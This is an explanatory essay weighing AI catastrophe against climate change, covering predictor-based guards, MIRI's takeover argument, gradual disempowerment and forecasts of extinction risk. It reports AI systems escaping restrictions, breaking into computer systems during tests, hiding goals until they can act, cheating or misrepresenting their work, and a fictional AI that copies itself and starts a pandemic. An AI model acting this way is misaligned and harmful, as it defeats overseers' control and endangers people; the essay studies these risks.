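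A climate ministry could ask such a system how likely a carbon tax is to cut emissions by a fifth within ten years. Ministers would still have to decide whether to introduce the tax, pass the law and face the voters. The system therefore cannot provide the benefits a machine might achieve by acting, a limitation that matters most when events move too fast for ministers to respond.

In Scientific American, Russell dismissed an older proposal to keep question-answering machines behind a firewall. He pointed out that nobody has built a firewall that is secure against ordinary people, let alone superintelligent machines. This objection applies less to Bengio's proposal because it relies on the machine having no goal of escaping. But it is hard to make sure that training produces a predictor with no goals, because a system with goals might give the same answers until it had a chance to achieve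 them.

Users could also turn a predictor into an agent with a short program that repeatedly queries it for the action most likely to lower carbon dioxide and carries out the answer. If the most reliable way to reach the target was to get rid of people, an accurate predictor might give that as its answer. The program would then carry out an action that a minister would reject. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that the market would favour agents, because a system that acts is worth more than one that only advises.

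Bengio proposes using the predictor as a guard for agents. Before an agent acted, the predictor would estimate the chance of serious harm, and the guard would block the action if that chance was too high. Small risks could still add up. If the limit were 0.1 per cent and an agent took 10,000 actions, each with an independent 0.05 per cent risk, the guard would allow every action, yet the chance of serious harm at least once would be over 99 per cent. The guard would have to limit an agent's total risk as well as the risk of each action.

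### Narrow tools

Some AI systems can do only one kind of work. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, trained on about four decades of weather records, can produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute. The company's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins. Neither could plan to resist being switched off, because GraphCast models only the weather and AlphaFold models only molecules.

Russell thinks that restricting AI to such tools would mean giving up a great deal. He estimates that general-purpose AI could raise living standards everywhere to a level considered comfortable in rich countries, raising yearly world output from $76 trillion to $750 trillion. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the gain is worth (750 − 76)/0.05, or about $13,500 trillion. This figure ignores politics and assumes the whole increase arrives at once. If the change takes ten years, the gain falls to $9,400 trillion.

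Relying on narrow tools instead of a general system looks like a smaller sacrifice for climate change, since narrow tools already help and many of the remaining delays come from permits and construction. A general system might plan a whole power network and direct robots to build it, which no collection of narrow tools could do unaided. But any choice it made about whose valley the pylons should cross would be a political decision.

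Limiting an AI system to a narrow task makes a takeover by the machine very unlikely, but does less to prevent side effects or misuse. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell argues that the narrow algorithms that select social media posts learn to make users more predictable, because predictable people are easier to get clicks from. He suggests this may be adding to extremism in many countries. A protein model could also help someone design a toxin.

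Users may soon want more than narrow tools. Someone with separate programs for forecasting, buying materials and scheduling work will want another program to coordinate them, and if that program is capable enough, the result is a general agent again.

### Approval at every step

People could also let a general machine plan freely but require a person to approve each step before it happens. That person would need to understand the step and have time to consider it. Wiener doubted that people would have the time. He wrote that machines can finish a task long before anyone understands how they did it, so human criticism may come too late to matter.

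A system that proposed one action a second would produce 86,400 a day. A person who spent a minute on each could review 480 in an eight-hour shift, so reviewing them all would take 180 people. Many would probably start approving actions without reading them. Even careful reviewers could miss a harmful plan if they saw only its parts. Each post in a campaign against having children might be harmless by itself, so reviewers would need to approve whole plans as well as single actions.

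Human approval delays physical work less than critics often suppose. If a machine does 1,000 hours of design work in one hour and people take ten hours to check it, the work still gets done about 90 times faster than before. A two-week review of the plans for a cable factory adds only about 1 per cent to the time it takes to build. But the same review would make the machine useless for defending a computer network, where an attack can succeed in minutes.

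The objection that users will prefer systems that act is therefore strong where speed is valuable and mistakes do little harm. Few people will want to approve every adjustment to a heat pump, and they needn't, because the worst likely result is a cold house. But spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere would take years and affect every country, so a few months' delay for review would be a minor drawback. An impatient government might still skip the review, and no binding treaty yet deals specifically with such spraying. Russell is more hopeful about getting experts to agree on safe designs than about enforcing them, since governments have never managed to stop people from writing malicious software.

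## Would catastrophe come as one event or as a build-up of ordinary problems?

Catastrophe could come either way. A superintelligent machine might overpower humanity in one abrupt event, or AI might worsen ordinary problems such as fraud, unemployment and distrust until society collapses under a shock it would once have survived. People might also gradually lose control of their future without any disaster. Some researchers expect none of this, because they think institutions will cope with AI much as they coped with electricity.

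### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive catastrophes from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt event, such as an AI takeover, that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. An accumulative catastrophe builds through smaller harms that weaken society until "a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

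Decisive and accumulative catastrophes can both end abruptly, so it helps to ask whether a healthy society would have survived the final event. If a machine could defeat humanity at its strongest, the catastrophe is decisive. If a cyberattack destroys a society only because earlier problems had used up its money, trust and spare power stations, the catastrophe is accumulative. In that case, most of the causes and most of the chances to prevent the catastrophe come years before the attack.

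### The case for a takeover

MIRI wrote *The Problem* independently of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), but the two make nearly the same case, which is unsurprising because Soares is the president of Yudkowsky's institute. The case has five steps, and each needs an assumption:

1. AI will far surpass people. This assumes that nothing keeps it near the level of the best human scientists for long.
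2. It will pursue long-term goals persistently. This assumes that nobody can build a machine that completes long, difficult projects without such persistence.
3. Its goals will be wrong. This assumes that training can't reliably produce the goals developers intend, and that tests won't reveal the failure in time.
4. Those goals will lead it to kill or disempower people. This assumes that it cares little about them and gains more from their land, energy and materials than from their work.
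5. It will succeed. This assumes that neither people nor other AI systems can stop it.

MIRI's evidence that AI won't stall at the human level includes AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go from scratch and surpassed every human player in three days. But the program could play millions of games against itself, and nobody can practise running a country that way. In a LessWrong discussion of MIRI's essay, a critic objected that AI had not vastly outperformed people at chess, mathematics or programming as soon as it could do them. A defender of the essay conceded that its wording was hyperbolic. The critic thought that three years of roughly human-level AI would make a takeover about a third as likely, partly because the world could use those systems.

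The chess program Stockfish shows what MIRI means by persistence. It changes its plans whenever an opponent blocks them, but never stops trying to win. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes another example from the book, in which OpenAI's o1 model had to retrieve files by breaking into computer systems, but the programmers had forgotten to start one of the servers. The model found an open port, started the server and finished the job. Such persistence can be limited to one task, though. A builder may overcome every obstacle to finishing a house and still go home when it is done, so MIRI has to assume that a superintelligence would have more open-ended goals.

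Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to give AI the wrong goals because evolution did something similar to humans. People who enjoyed sugar found more energy-rich food and were more likely to survive, but their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and provides no energy. Likewise, a machine trained to win people's approval might drug them so that they express happiness. Kraus (2025) replies in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that AI engineers can pause training, test the results and correct them, which nobody could do with evolution.

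Much then depends on how reliable such tests are. A defender of MIRI in the LessWrong discussion compared developers to people raising a dragon in a city. However much they learn from the baby, they have to predict correctly how the adult will behave, because it can burn the city down. If 24 things change as it grows, the keepers may see early signs of 12 and foresee another 6, but the remaining 6 will surprise them. The critic answered that a machine built in America usually works in Australia too, so MIRI has to say which differences matter and why. Anthropic's experience partly supports both sides. Its tests did not show how reckless Mythos 5 could be, but everyone survived, and a later model did better.

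MIRI adds that a superintelligence might kill people as a side effect of building things, because the heat from its machinery could make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months. The timing depends on how fast machines can make more machines. Data centres now use about 55 gigawatts on average, and that would have to double about 17 times for the waste heat alone to eventually warm the planet by roughly 10°C. Power use would reach that level in four months if it doubled every week, but if it doubled every year, people would have 17 years to notice.

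MIRI explains why people would lose by imagining a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as anyone else, or about 200 years of thinking every week. It accepts that experiments would slow them down. Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story about an AI called Sable, which steals a copy of itself, gains access to biological laboratories, starts a pandemic and eventually covers the Earth with power plants. They say in *One Extinction Scenario*, on the book's website, that the story isn't a prediction. Kraus points out that tighter security at the AI company or the laboratories might have stopped Sable, and that other AI systems could have watched it for signs of scheming. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people could keep those other systems on their side.

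Kraus also finds the world around Sable implausibly passive. When the story begins, Sable can already prove the Riemann Hypothesis, yet its makers do no real safety testing and governments have no meaningful rules. Claude has probably now helped to prove the same hypothesis, and the real world looks more alert than the one in the story. Companies test and monitor their models, and American officials are investigating the Hugging Face break-in. But OpenAI's handling of the warnings before that break-in was uncomfortably close to the carelessness in the story.

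All five steps have to hold. If each were 90 per cent likely given the ones before it, the whole sequence would have a 59 per cent chance of happening. That is still terrifying, but it is far less certain than the book's title suggests.

A decisive catastrophe might happen even if machines obey people. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks many people dismiss the danger because they find rogue machines implausible. He thinks the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence would confer, and how much easier it would make it to create dangerous technologies. If he is right, giving machines the right goals would not be enough, because people could still misuse them.

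### A perfect storm in 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates an accumulative catastrophe with a scenario set in 2040, when AI helps run homes, industry and much of public life. She calls it "the perfect storm MISTER", after the initials of the harms that combine in it.

| Harm | Situation by 2040 | What it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | AI assistants and fake videos feed people personalised propaganda | Public debate |
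| Insecurity | Criminals take over household devices, and small laboratories design deadlier germs | Infrastructure and trust in messages |
| Surveillance and erosion of trust | Democracies watch their citizens almost as closely as dictatorships do | Protest and elections |
| Economic destabilisation | Nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs have gone, and rival American and Chinese blocs have split world trade | Incomes and international cooperation |
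| Rights infringement | AI profiles people without explanation | Faith in fair treatment |

Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets that were already unstable collapse, and people riot. Years of disinformation have divided the public, so governments struggle to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail as well. With every government dealing with its own crisis, nobody can organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

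AI-enabled crime causes much of the early damage in this scenario. Criminals first steal identities through smart mirrors and refrigerators, and networks of hijacked devices later become powerful enough to attack national power grids. Ordinary fraud would add to the strain, because someone who has lost money to a perfect imitation of her daughter's voice may not believe a genuine emergency call.

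Kasirzadeh uses climate change only as a comparison, because each emission seems minor while the total can do irreversible damage. But climate disasters could easily add to such a build-up themselves. A heatwave increases the use of air conditioning and cuts the output of power stations that need cool river water, so a cyberattack during a heatwave could do far more harm than the same attack in mild weather. Repeated floods would also use up money and tie up repair crews. AI flood warnings could save lives, but only among people who still believed official warnings.

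Connections between systems matter even more than the weakness of each one. Suppose a country can avoid disaster as long as electricity, payments or trusted public information keeps working. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of failing in a crisis, all three fail together in one crisis out of 1,000. If years of damage raise each chance to 30 per cent, all three fail in 27. Now suppose a power cut has an 80 per cent chance of stopping payments, and a stop in payments has the same chance of cutting off public information. All three then fail in 64 crises out of 1,000 if the risk of a power cut is still 10 per cent, and in 192 if it is 30 per cent. A radio network with its own generators might therefore do more good than a slightly more reliable grid.

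The weakest part of the scenario is its claim that civilisation would never recover. The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's people, and Europe recovered. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is much more tightly connected than past civilisations, as COVID-19 showed. That explains how a collapse could spread everywhere, but not why the survivors could never rebuild. In a textbook chapter, *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) cite an argument that irrecoverable collapse is possible but extremely unlikely. The damage might become permanent if the combatants in the scenario's wars used engineered diseases, or if a government used the existing surveillance to make itself impossible to remove. Without something like that, the scenario is a terrible disaster but not an existential catastrophe.

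Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to consider a gradual build-up less plausible than a single decisive event. Her scenario needs fewer unproven technologies than the Sable scenario. But it requires harm to build up faster than people repair it, and she has not shown that it would. She calls for computer simulations to examine the idea.

### Losing influence without a disaster

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how catastrophe could build up gradually, without a takeover or a collapse. Governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. A government that relies on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and employed, and soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI does the work and the fighting, those protections disappear. Citizens might still vote, but officials would have much less to fear from ignoring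 them.

Oil-rich countries give some idea of what could happen. Many governments that live on oil revenue tax their citizens lightly and give them little say. Norway stayed democratic after it found oil, but it already had strong democratic institutions. People might therefore keep their influence if they secured it before they lost their economic importance.

Nobody has to want this outcome for it to happen. Suppose two companies start at the same size. One leaves every decision to AI and grows by 8 per cent a year, while the other keeps people in charge and grows by 5 per cent. After 20 years the automated company is about 76 per cent larger, and investors, customers and tax collectors would all have sensible reasons to prefer it.

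However, somebody would still own the machines. If AI systems obeyed their owners, a few people might end up ruling the rest, which is bad in a different way from everyone losing power. Competition would limit the owners too, because one who kept overruling the AI for the public's benefit would lose business to those who didn't.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) add in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that handing over decisions becomes an existential catastrophe only if people permanently lose any realistic way to take them back, which could happen while they remained alive and prosperous. A city that lets AI run its water supply can take back control as long as some engineers remember how to run the supply themselves. After the last of them has retired, it may have no practical way to do so. Grey and Segerie call this kind of dependence "enfeeblement" and note that it can happen without any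 single AI system behaving badly.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that AI will break sharply with the past. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it with electricity and the internet, which transformed society without escaping human control. They expect AI's largest effects to take decades, because companies must turn inventions into products, and workers, customers and laws must then adapt. Factory owners needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors, since they first had to redesign their factories. Such delays give people time to notice and correct failures. For example, a system that took orders too literally would fail at minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones.

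Narayanan and Kapoor expect accidents, misuse and growing inequality, and in later essays they stress that "normal" does not mean trivial or predictable. Late in 2025 they wrote an essay with forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. The two groups agreed that AI would be a normal technology until a strong form of AGI existed, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon. They disagree mainly about whether strong AGI will arrive soon.

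Yudkowsky and Soares reject the comparison with earlier inventions. According to *Grown, Not Crafted*, on their book's website, modern AI violates many assumptions that people usually make about human inventions. For instance, some of OpenAI's agents looked for ways around their restrictions, which an electric motor doesn't do.

The Hugging Face break-in also exposes a gap in the argument that slow adoption may give society decades to adapt. Those agents did their damage during the company's own test, so the harm did not depend on customers adopting anything. But the damage was limited and investigations followed, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Their view is persuasive for harms that leave time to respond, though the response can still be slow. Leaded petrol, which unlike an AI agent cannot make plans, took decades to ban.

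### Predictions and safeguards

These accounts make different predictions, so events could count for or against them.

| Account | What it predicts | What would count against it | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive catastrophe | Clumsy deception at first, then few warnings | Alignment methods that keep working as systems grow more powerful | A worldwide halt to superintelligence |
| Accumulative catastrophe | Failures that spread between systems, and slower recovery from each shock | Recovery that keeps pace with the harm | Regulators in each sector who share information |
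| Gradual disempowerment | A shrinking human role in work and decisions, even in good times | People who successfully take decisions back from AI | Limits on how much authority people hand over |
| Normal technology | Slow adoption, visible accidents and gradual correction | Systems that spread or escape faster than people can respond | Stronger defences and ordinary regulation |

People who expect a decisive catastrophe also predict few warnings, which makes their case hard to test. A year without warnings could mean that AI systems are safe or that they have become better at hiding their aims. Evidence about an accumulative catastrophe should be easier to collect. For example, officials could record how long hospitals take to recover from each cyberattack.

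MIRI wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence worldwide. As a start, it proposes an "off switch", which would involve tracking the relevant chips and confining advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites. Kasirzadeh would guard against a decisive catastrophe with central controls like those on nuclear weapons. She would also have many smaller bodies watch for accumulating harm, as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. They warn that keeping AI in a few hands could create single points of failure.

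These safeguards can conflict. An agency powerful enough to control the world's advanced chips would reduce the danger of a takeover, but it would also concentrate power, which could make gradual disempowerment or tyranny more likely. Other safeguards could help against more than one danger. MIRI suggests that its off switch could also deal with lesser accidents, such as bots spreading misinformation during a health emergency. Backup power and secure laboratories are worth having whichever view is right, although they probably wouldn't stop a determined superintelligence.

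### Does talk of extinction distract people?

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. The complaint is that dramatic warnings draw attention away from harms such as biased software and surveillance. Some remarks by people who give these warnings have encouraged that complaint. Kasirzadeh reports that Hinton said the concerns of Timnit Gebru, a researcher known for her work on AI's social harms, were different from his and not "existentially serious".

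If accumulative catastrophe is a real danger, the contrast between present harms and existential risk is partly mistaken, because reducing fraud or surveillance now would also reduce existential risk. But not every present harm would be existential. A hiring program that rejects qualified women, for example, is unjust even if it doesn't endanger civilisation.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the complaint that talk of existential risk draws attention away from the harms AI already causes. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, and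 then reported how worried they were about various risks.

Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more to begin with. This is good evidence against the idea that worrying more about extinction makes people worry less about discrimination or misinformation.

The experiments had people read only a few headlines, though, so they did not measure behaviour or what years of such coverage might do. A voter can worry about two things at once, but a parliamentary committee can't spend the same hearing day on both, and a foundation can't give the same money to two projects. The complaint is often about those choices. To test whether it is right about them, researchers would have to count hearings, grants and newspaper pages before and after prominent warnings about extinction, and estimate what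 would have happened without the warnings.

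## How likely is AI catastrophe, and how does it compare with climate change?

Nobody can calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe, and published estimates for this century run from about 0.1 per cent to well over 50 per cent. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that AI is about 100 times as likely as climate change to destroy humanity's future. But climate change is far more certain to do serious harm short of that, because it is already doing so.

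### How people arrive at a number

People usually estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe either by breaking it into steps and multiplying the chances of each, or by asking many people and reporting the median, or middle, answer. Nobody can check these estimates the way they can check weather forecasts. If a forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance of rain on 100 different days, it should rain on about ten of them. But there will be only one outcome for humanity by 2100, and survival would be consistent with both a 1 per cent and a 30 per cent chance of extinction.

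Some figures are barely estimates. The historian Timothy Garton Ash (2026) reports in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* that Hinton put the chance of extinction at 50 per cent "because I haven't got a clue how to estimate the real number". On other occasions Hinton has said 10 to 20 per cent. Ignorance doesn't justify 50 per cent, because the same reasoning would give 50 per cent each to a permanent dictatorship and to lasting freedom and abundance. Only one of the three can happen, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 100 per cent.

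### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known step-by-step estimate is by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates how likely a certain kind of AI system is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, make plans, and understand what they could do with power over people.

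Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting contests, how likely Carlsmith's premises were. He published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* Each percentage below assumes the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Product so far | Superforecasters, 2023 | Product so far |
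|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at an acceptable cost | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| 4. Some systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| 5. This grows until nearly everyone has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
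| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much more optimistic about the rest. Using their figures for premises 4 and 5 in his calculation lowers his estimate from 5.1 per cent to 0.25 per cent. Setting both premises at 90 per cent instead raises it to 16 per cent, so these two judgements can change the result about 65-fold. Carlsmith found a similarly wide range, from about 1 to 40 per cent, when he tried low and high values for all six premises. He admitted that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10 per cent.

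The disagreement over premise 5 is the largest, and the superforecasters have a reasonable case. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and by one estimate COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. A trillion-dollar disaster would give governments a strong reason to act while people were still in charge. But Carlsmith warns that they might not have enough time if AI were improving very quickly.

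Premise 6 is mostly a question of ethics, as Carlsmith points out, so a good forecasting record is little help in judging it. If every permanent loss of control counts as an existential catastrophe, as it does under the usual definition, the product of the superforecasters' probabilities rises from 0.2 to 0.5 per cent.

Long chains of premises also tend to produce low estimates. A forecaster who won't go above 90 per cent on any premise can't get more than 53 per cent from six, however strong the evidence. When the superforecasters judged the whole chain at once, they gave 1 per cent, five times what their separate answers imply. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that Carlsmith breaks only catastrophe into required steps, when lasting safety may need just as many things to go right. If safety required four successes, each 80 per cent likely, the chance of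 failure would be 59 per cent.

Carlsmith's number may also be too high. He notes that detailed stories about the future usually turn out wrong, and that most people he discusses the subject with are already worried about it.

### What other people have estimated

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within 100 years at 1 in 10. According to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020), he put the chance from climate change at about 1 in 1,000 and from all risks combined at 1 in 6. These are his personal judgements, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that they are meant only to show the right order of magnitude.

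Others have collected the views of groups. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 superforecasters and experts, who made forecasts and were supposed to try to persuade each other. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller project in which people worried about AI and sceptics spent weeks trying to find out why they disagreed.

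| Source | Who answered | Outcome | Median or personal estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Ord | Existential catastrophe from AI within 100 years | 10% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | 5%, later over 10% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters; experts | AI kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 2.1%; 12% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters; experts | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.4%; 3% |
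| Good Judgment, 2023 | Superforecasters | Same as Carlsmith's | 1% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI researchers | AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 5% |
| Adversarial collaboration, 2024 | Worried experts; sceptics | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20%; 0.12% |

The wording of a question can affect the answers as much as the choice of people surveyed. AI Impacts asked another group of the researchers it surveyed how likely the same outcome was from one particular cause, people's inability to control AI. Their median answer was 10 per cent, twice the figure for AI in general, although the outcome can't be more likely from one AI-related cause than from all of them combined. Many of these researchers had probably not thought about the number before they were asked.

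The tournament forecasts have a different weakness. A participant who commented on Carlsmith's post said that their group barely argued and that the estimates took less effort than people assume. The superforecasters also underestimated AI progress, giving AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave it 8.6 per cent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal results in July 2025.

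That mistake is a reason to trust the superforecasters less about how soon powerful AI will arrive. It matters less for their low estimate of catastrophe, because they disagreed with Carlsmith mostly about what would happen after such systems existed. The experts know more about the technology, but many of them chose to study AI risk because they were already worried.

### Extinction and lesser disasters

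Climate change ranks low in these lists because killing everyone is very hard. In *The Extinction Tournament*, the blogger Scott Alexander suggests that forecasters rated AI as the most likely cause of extinction because, unlike a pandemic, it could deliberately hunt down survivors. Climate change couldn't do this, and some of the planet would probably stay habitable. Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 allows for the chance that climate change is much more severe than many people expect. According to AlterNet, Ord also doesn't rule out a climate disaster that kills billions of people. Such a disaster is probably far more likely than extinction.

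Climate change is already causing smaller losses. The World Health Organization has estimated that it will cause about 250,000 additional deaths a year between 2030 and 2050, counting only heat, malaria, diarrhoea and undernourishment. If that rate lasted for a century, 25 million people would die. A 1-in-1,000 chance that climate change kills all eight billion people alive today amounts to eight million expected deaths. On these figures, the ordinary effects of climate change would cause about three times as many expected deaths as its worst case.

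For AI, the same arithmetic gives very different results depending on the estimate used. If an AI catastrophe killed everyone, Ord's 10 per cent would mean 800 million expected deaths. The tournament superforecasters' 0.4 per cent chance of extinction would mean about 30 million, close to the total for ordinary climate deaths. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' figure and counts only people alive today could therefore reasonably worry about both problems equally. If they also counted all the people who would never be born after an extinction, the expected loss from AI would again be far greater than that from climate change.

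AI could also do great damage without ending humanity. The superforecasters thought a disaster that killed a tenth of the population was about five times as likely as extinction. Garton Ash says he has no idea what p(doom) is but is more than 90 per cent sure of some AI disaster. He leaves "disaster" undefined, so it could mean anything from a long power cut to a war. Carlsmith's estimate also excludes harm that builds up until society collapses, unless it involves machines seeking power.

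### Is an intelligence explosion near?

The speed of AI progress affects nearly all these estimates, because slow progress would leave people more time to correct mistakes. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI may soon automate its own research and then compress years of progress into months or less. Their coauthors include Hinton, Bengio, and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic.

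Their argument starts with the number of researchers that AI could replace. They estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, a day. Models have used about 500,000 tokens on a task of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that AI as good as a top researcher would cost no more to run than today's models.

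A larger workforce speeds up progress only if the remaining ideas don't become too hard to find. Let *A* be the quality of AI software. If AI does all the research, and the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to *A*, then

d*A*/d*t* = *cA*^(1 + λ − β)

where *c* is a constant, λ measures how much extra researchers help and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues define *r* as λ/β, which is different from the ratio of gains in Good's argument. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

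Averaging estimates from three areas of AI research gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so *r* is about 1.4. Each doubling of *A* would then take 76 per cent as long as the previous one. If the first took 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months, after which progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

The data don't settle whether *r* is above 1, though, because the 90 per cent intervals for two of the three areas include values below 1. If *r* were 0.8 and β stayed the same, each doubling would take about 15 per cent longer than the last, and nine doublings would take more than six years. The historical data also come from years when computing power was growing fast, so some of the progress attributed to research may have come from better hardware. Chan and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They add that progress might stall because computing power or data runs short,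 because some tasks are hard to automate, or because training a new model can take three months or more.

Current AI does a great deal of research work but not all of it. Anthropic says AI wrote more than 80 per cent of its approved code by May 2026. It also says the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August. Anthropic has an interest in looking advanced, however, and it used its own models to make the ratings behind the second set of figures. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete, and that AI systems sometimes cheat or misrepresent their work. They judge that the gains from AI are not yet large enough to start an intelligence explosion but are probably getting close.

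Hattiangadi and colleagues argue that any rational estimate of p(doom) should be minuscule, because there is no evidence that AI will work out by itself how to build AGI. They say Chan and colleagues predict full automation of AI research by 2028, but Chan and colleagues are more cautious. They write that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI will automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028, and that full automation within a few years "should be taken seriously".

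Hattiangadi and colleagues also ask why machines should be able to build something more intelligent than people if people can't. But engineers often build things that surpass them without knowing in advance how those things will do it. The programmers of AlphaGo Zero couldn't have written down how to beat the world's best Go players, and training produced a program that could beat them. It's uncertain whether training can produce a better researcher in the same way, but the programmers' ignorance doesn't rule it out.

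The unforeseen bottlenecks they warn of, such as a missing idea from cognitive science, make an explosion uncertain, but not uncertain enough to make p(doom) minuscule. If "minuscule" means less than 1 in 1,000, and AGI would carry a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, the chance of AGI would have to be below 1 per cent. They give no reason to put it that low, especially over the whole century that Ord had in mind.

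The psychologist Steven Pinker has a related objection. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that if the trend continues, AI will at some point become more intelligent than people. This is a good answer to the claim that intelligence can't increase in any general way, but it doesn't establish how soon the increase will come or how much slow experiments will delay it.

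Other forecasters are bolder. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, published an update in November 2026. According to its title, cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), an intelligence explosion now looks likely in 2027. The evidence supports taking such dates seriously, but it is much stronger for the rapid automation of research than for an explosion. An explosion would not have to end in catastrophe, since AI might also speed up safety research.

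### Which beliefs divide optimists from pessimists?

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tested whether people disagree about AI because they want different things. They studied the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests have included many AI researchers and executives. They used language models to extract each guest's conclusions and reasons, then to compare optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and look for the point where each pair diverged.

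About 40 per cent of the underlying disagreements were about cause and effect, 26 per cent about what will happen, 19 per cent about present facts and only 11 per cent about values. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable but make different predictions. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, so that people can develop countermeasures on the way. Yampolskiy thinks a system that keeps changing itself can't be made permanently safe, and that humanity would get no second chance.

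Pessimists most often argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that take no account of people, or that technology would advance faster than people could oversee it. Optimists often said there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near future. Some added that AI lacks the drives that animals evolved, so it would have no motive to do harm.

Podcast guests are not a random sample, and what they say in public may not be what convinced them. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and found nothing invented, so the summaries seem fairly reliable. The adversarial collaboration also found that the two sides expected different things to happen. The worried group cared most about evidence on whether alignment research works, while the sceptics cared more about lethal new technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking. The July break-ins might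 change a sceptic's view only a little, since they were not a clear case of harmful power-seeking.

People who write about AI also disagree about whether it would remove other threats to humanity. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues that AI is much more likely to save humanity from the real existential threats, including asteroids and runaway climate change, than to destroy it. The article gives no probabilities, but Ord's estimates make it possible to test the claim.

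### What would averting climate extinction be worth?

Even if a superintelligence were certain to prevent climate change from destroying humanity's future, it would remove a risk that Ord puts at 1 in 1,000, which is a hundredth of the 1 in 10 risk he assigns to AI. The risk from actually building a superintelligence would be higher than 1 in 10, because his estimate allows for the possibility that nobody builds one this century.

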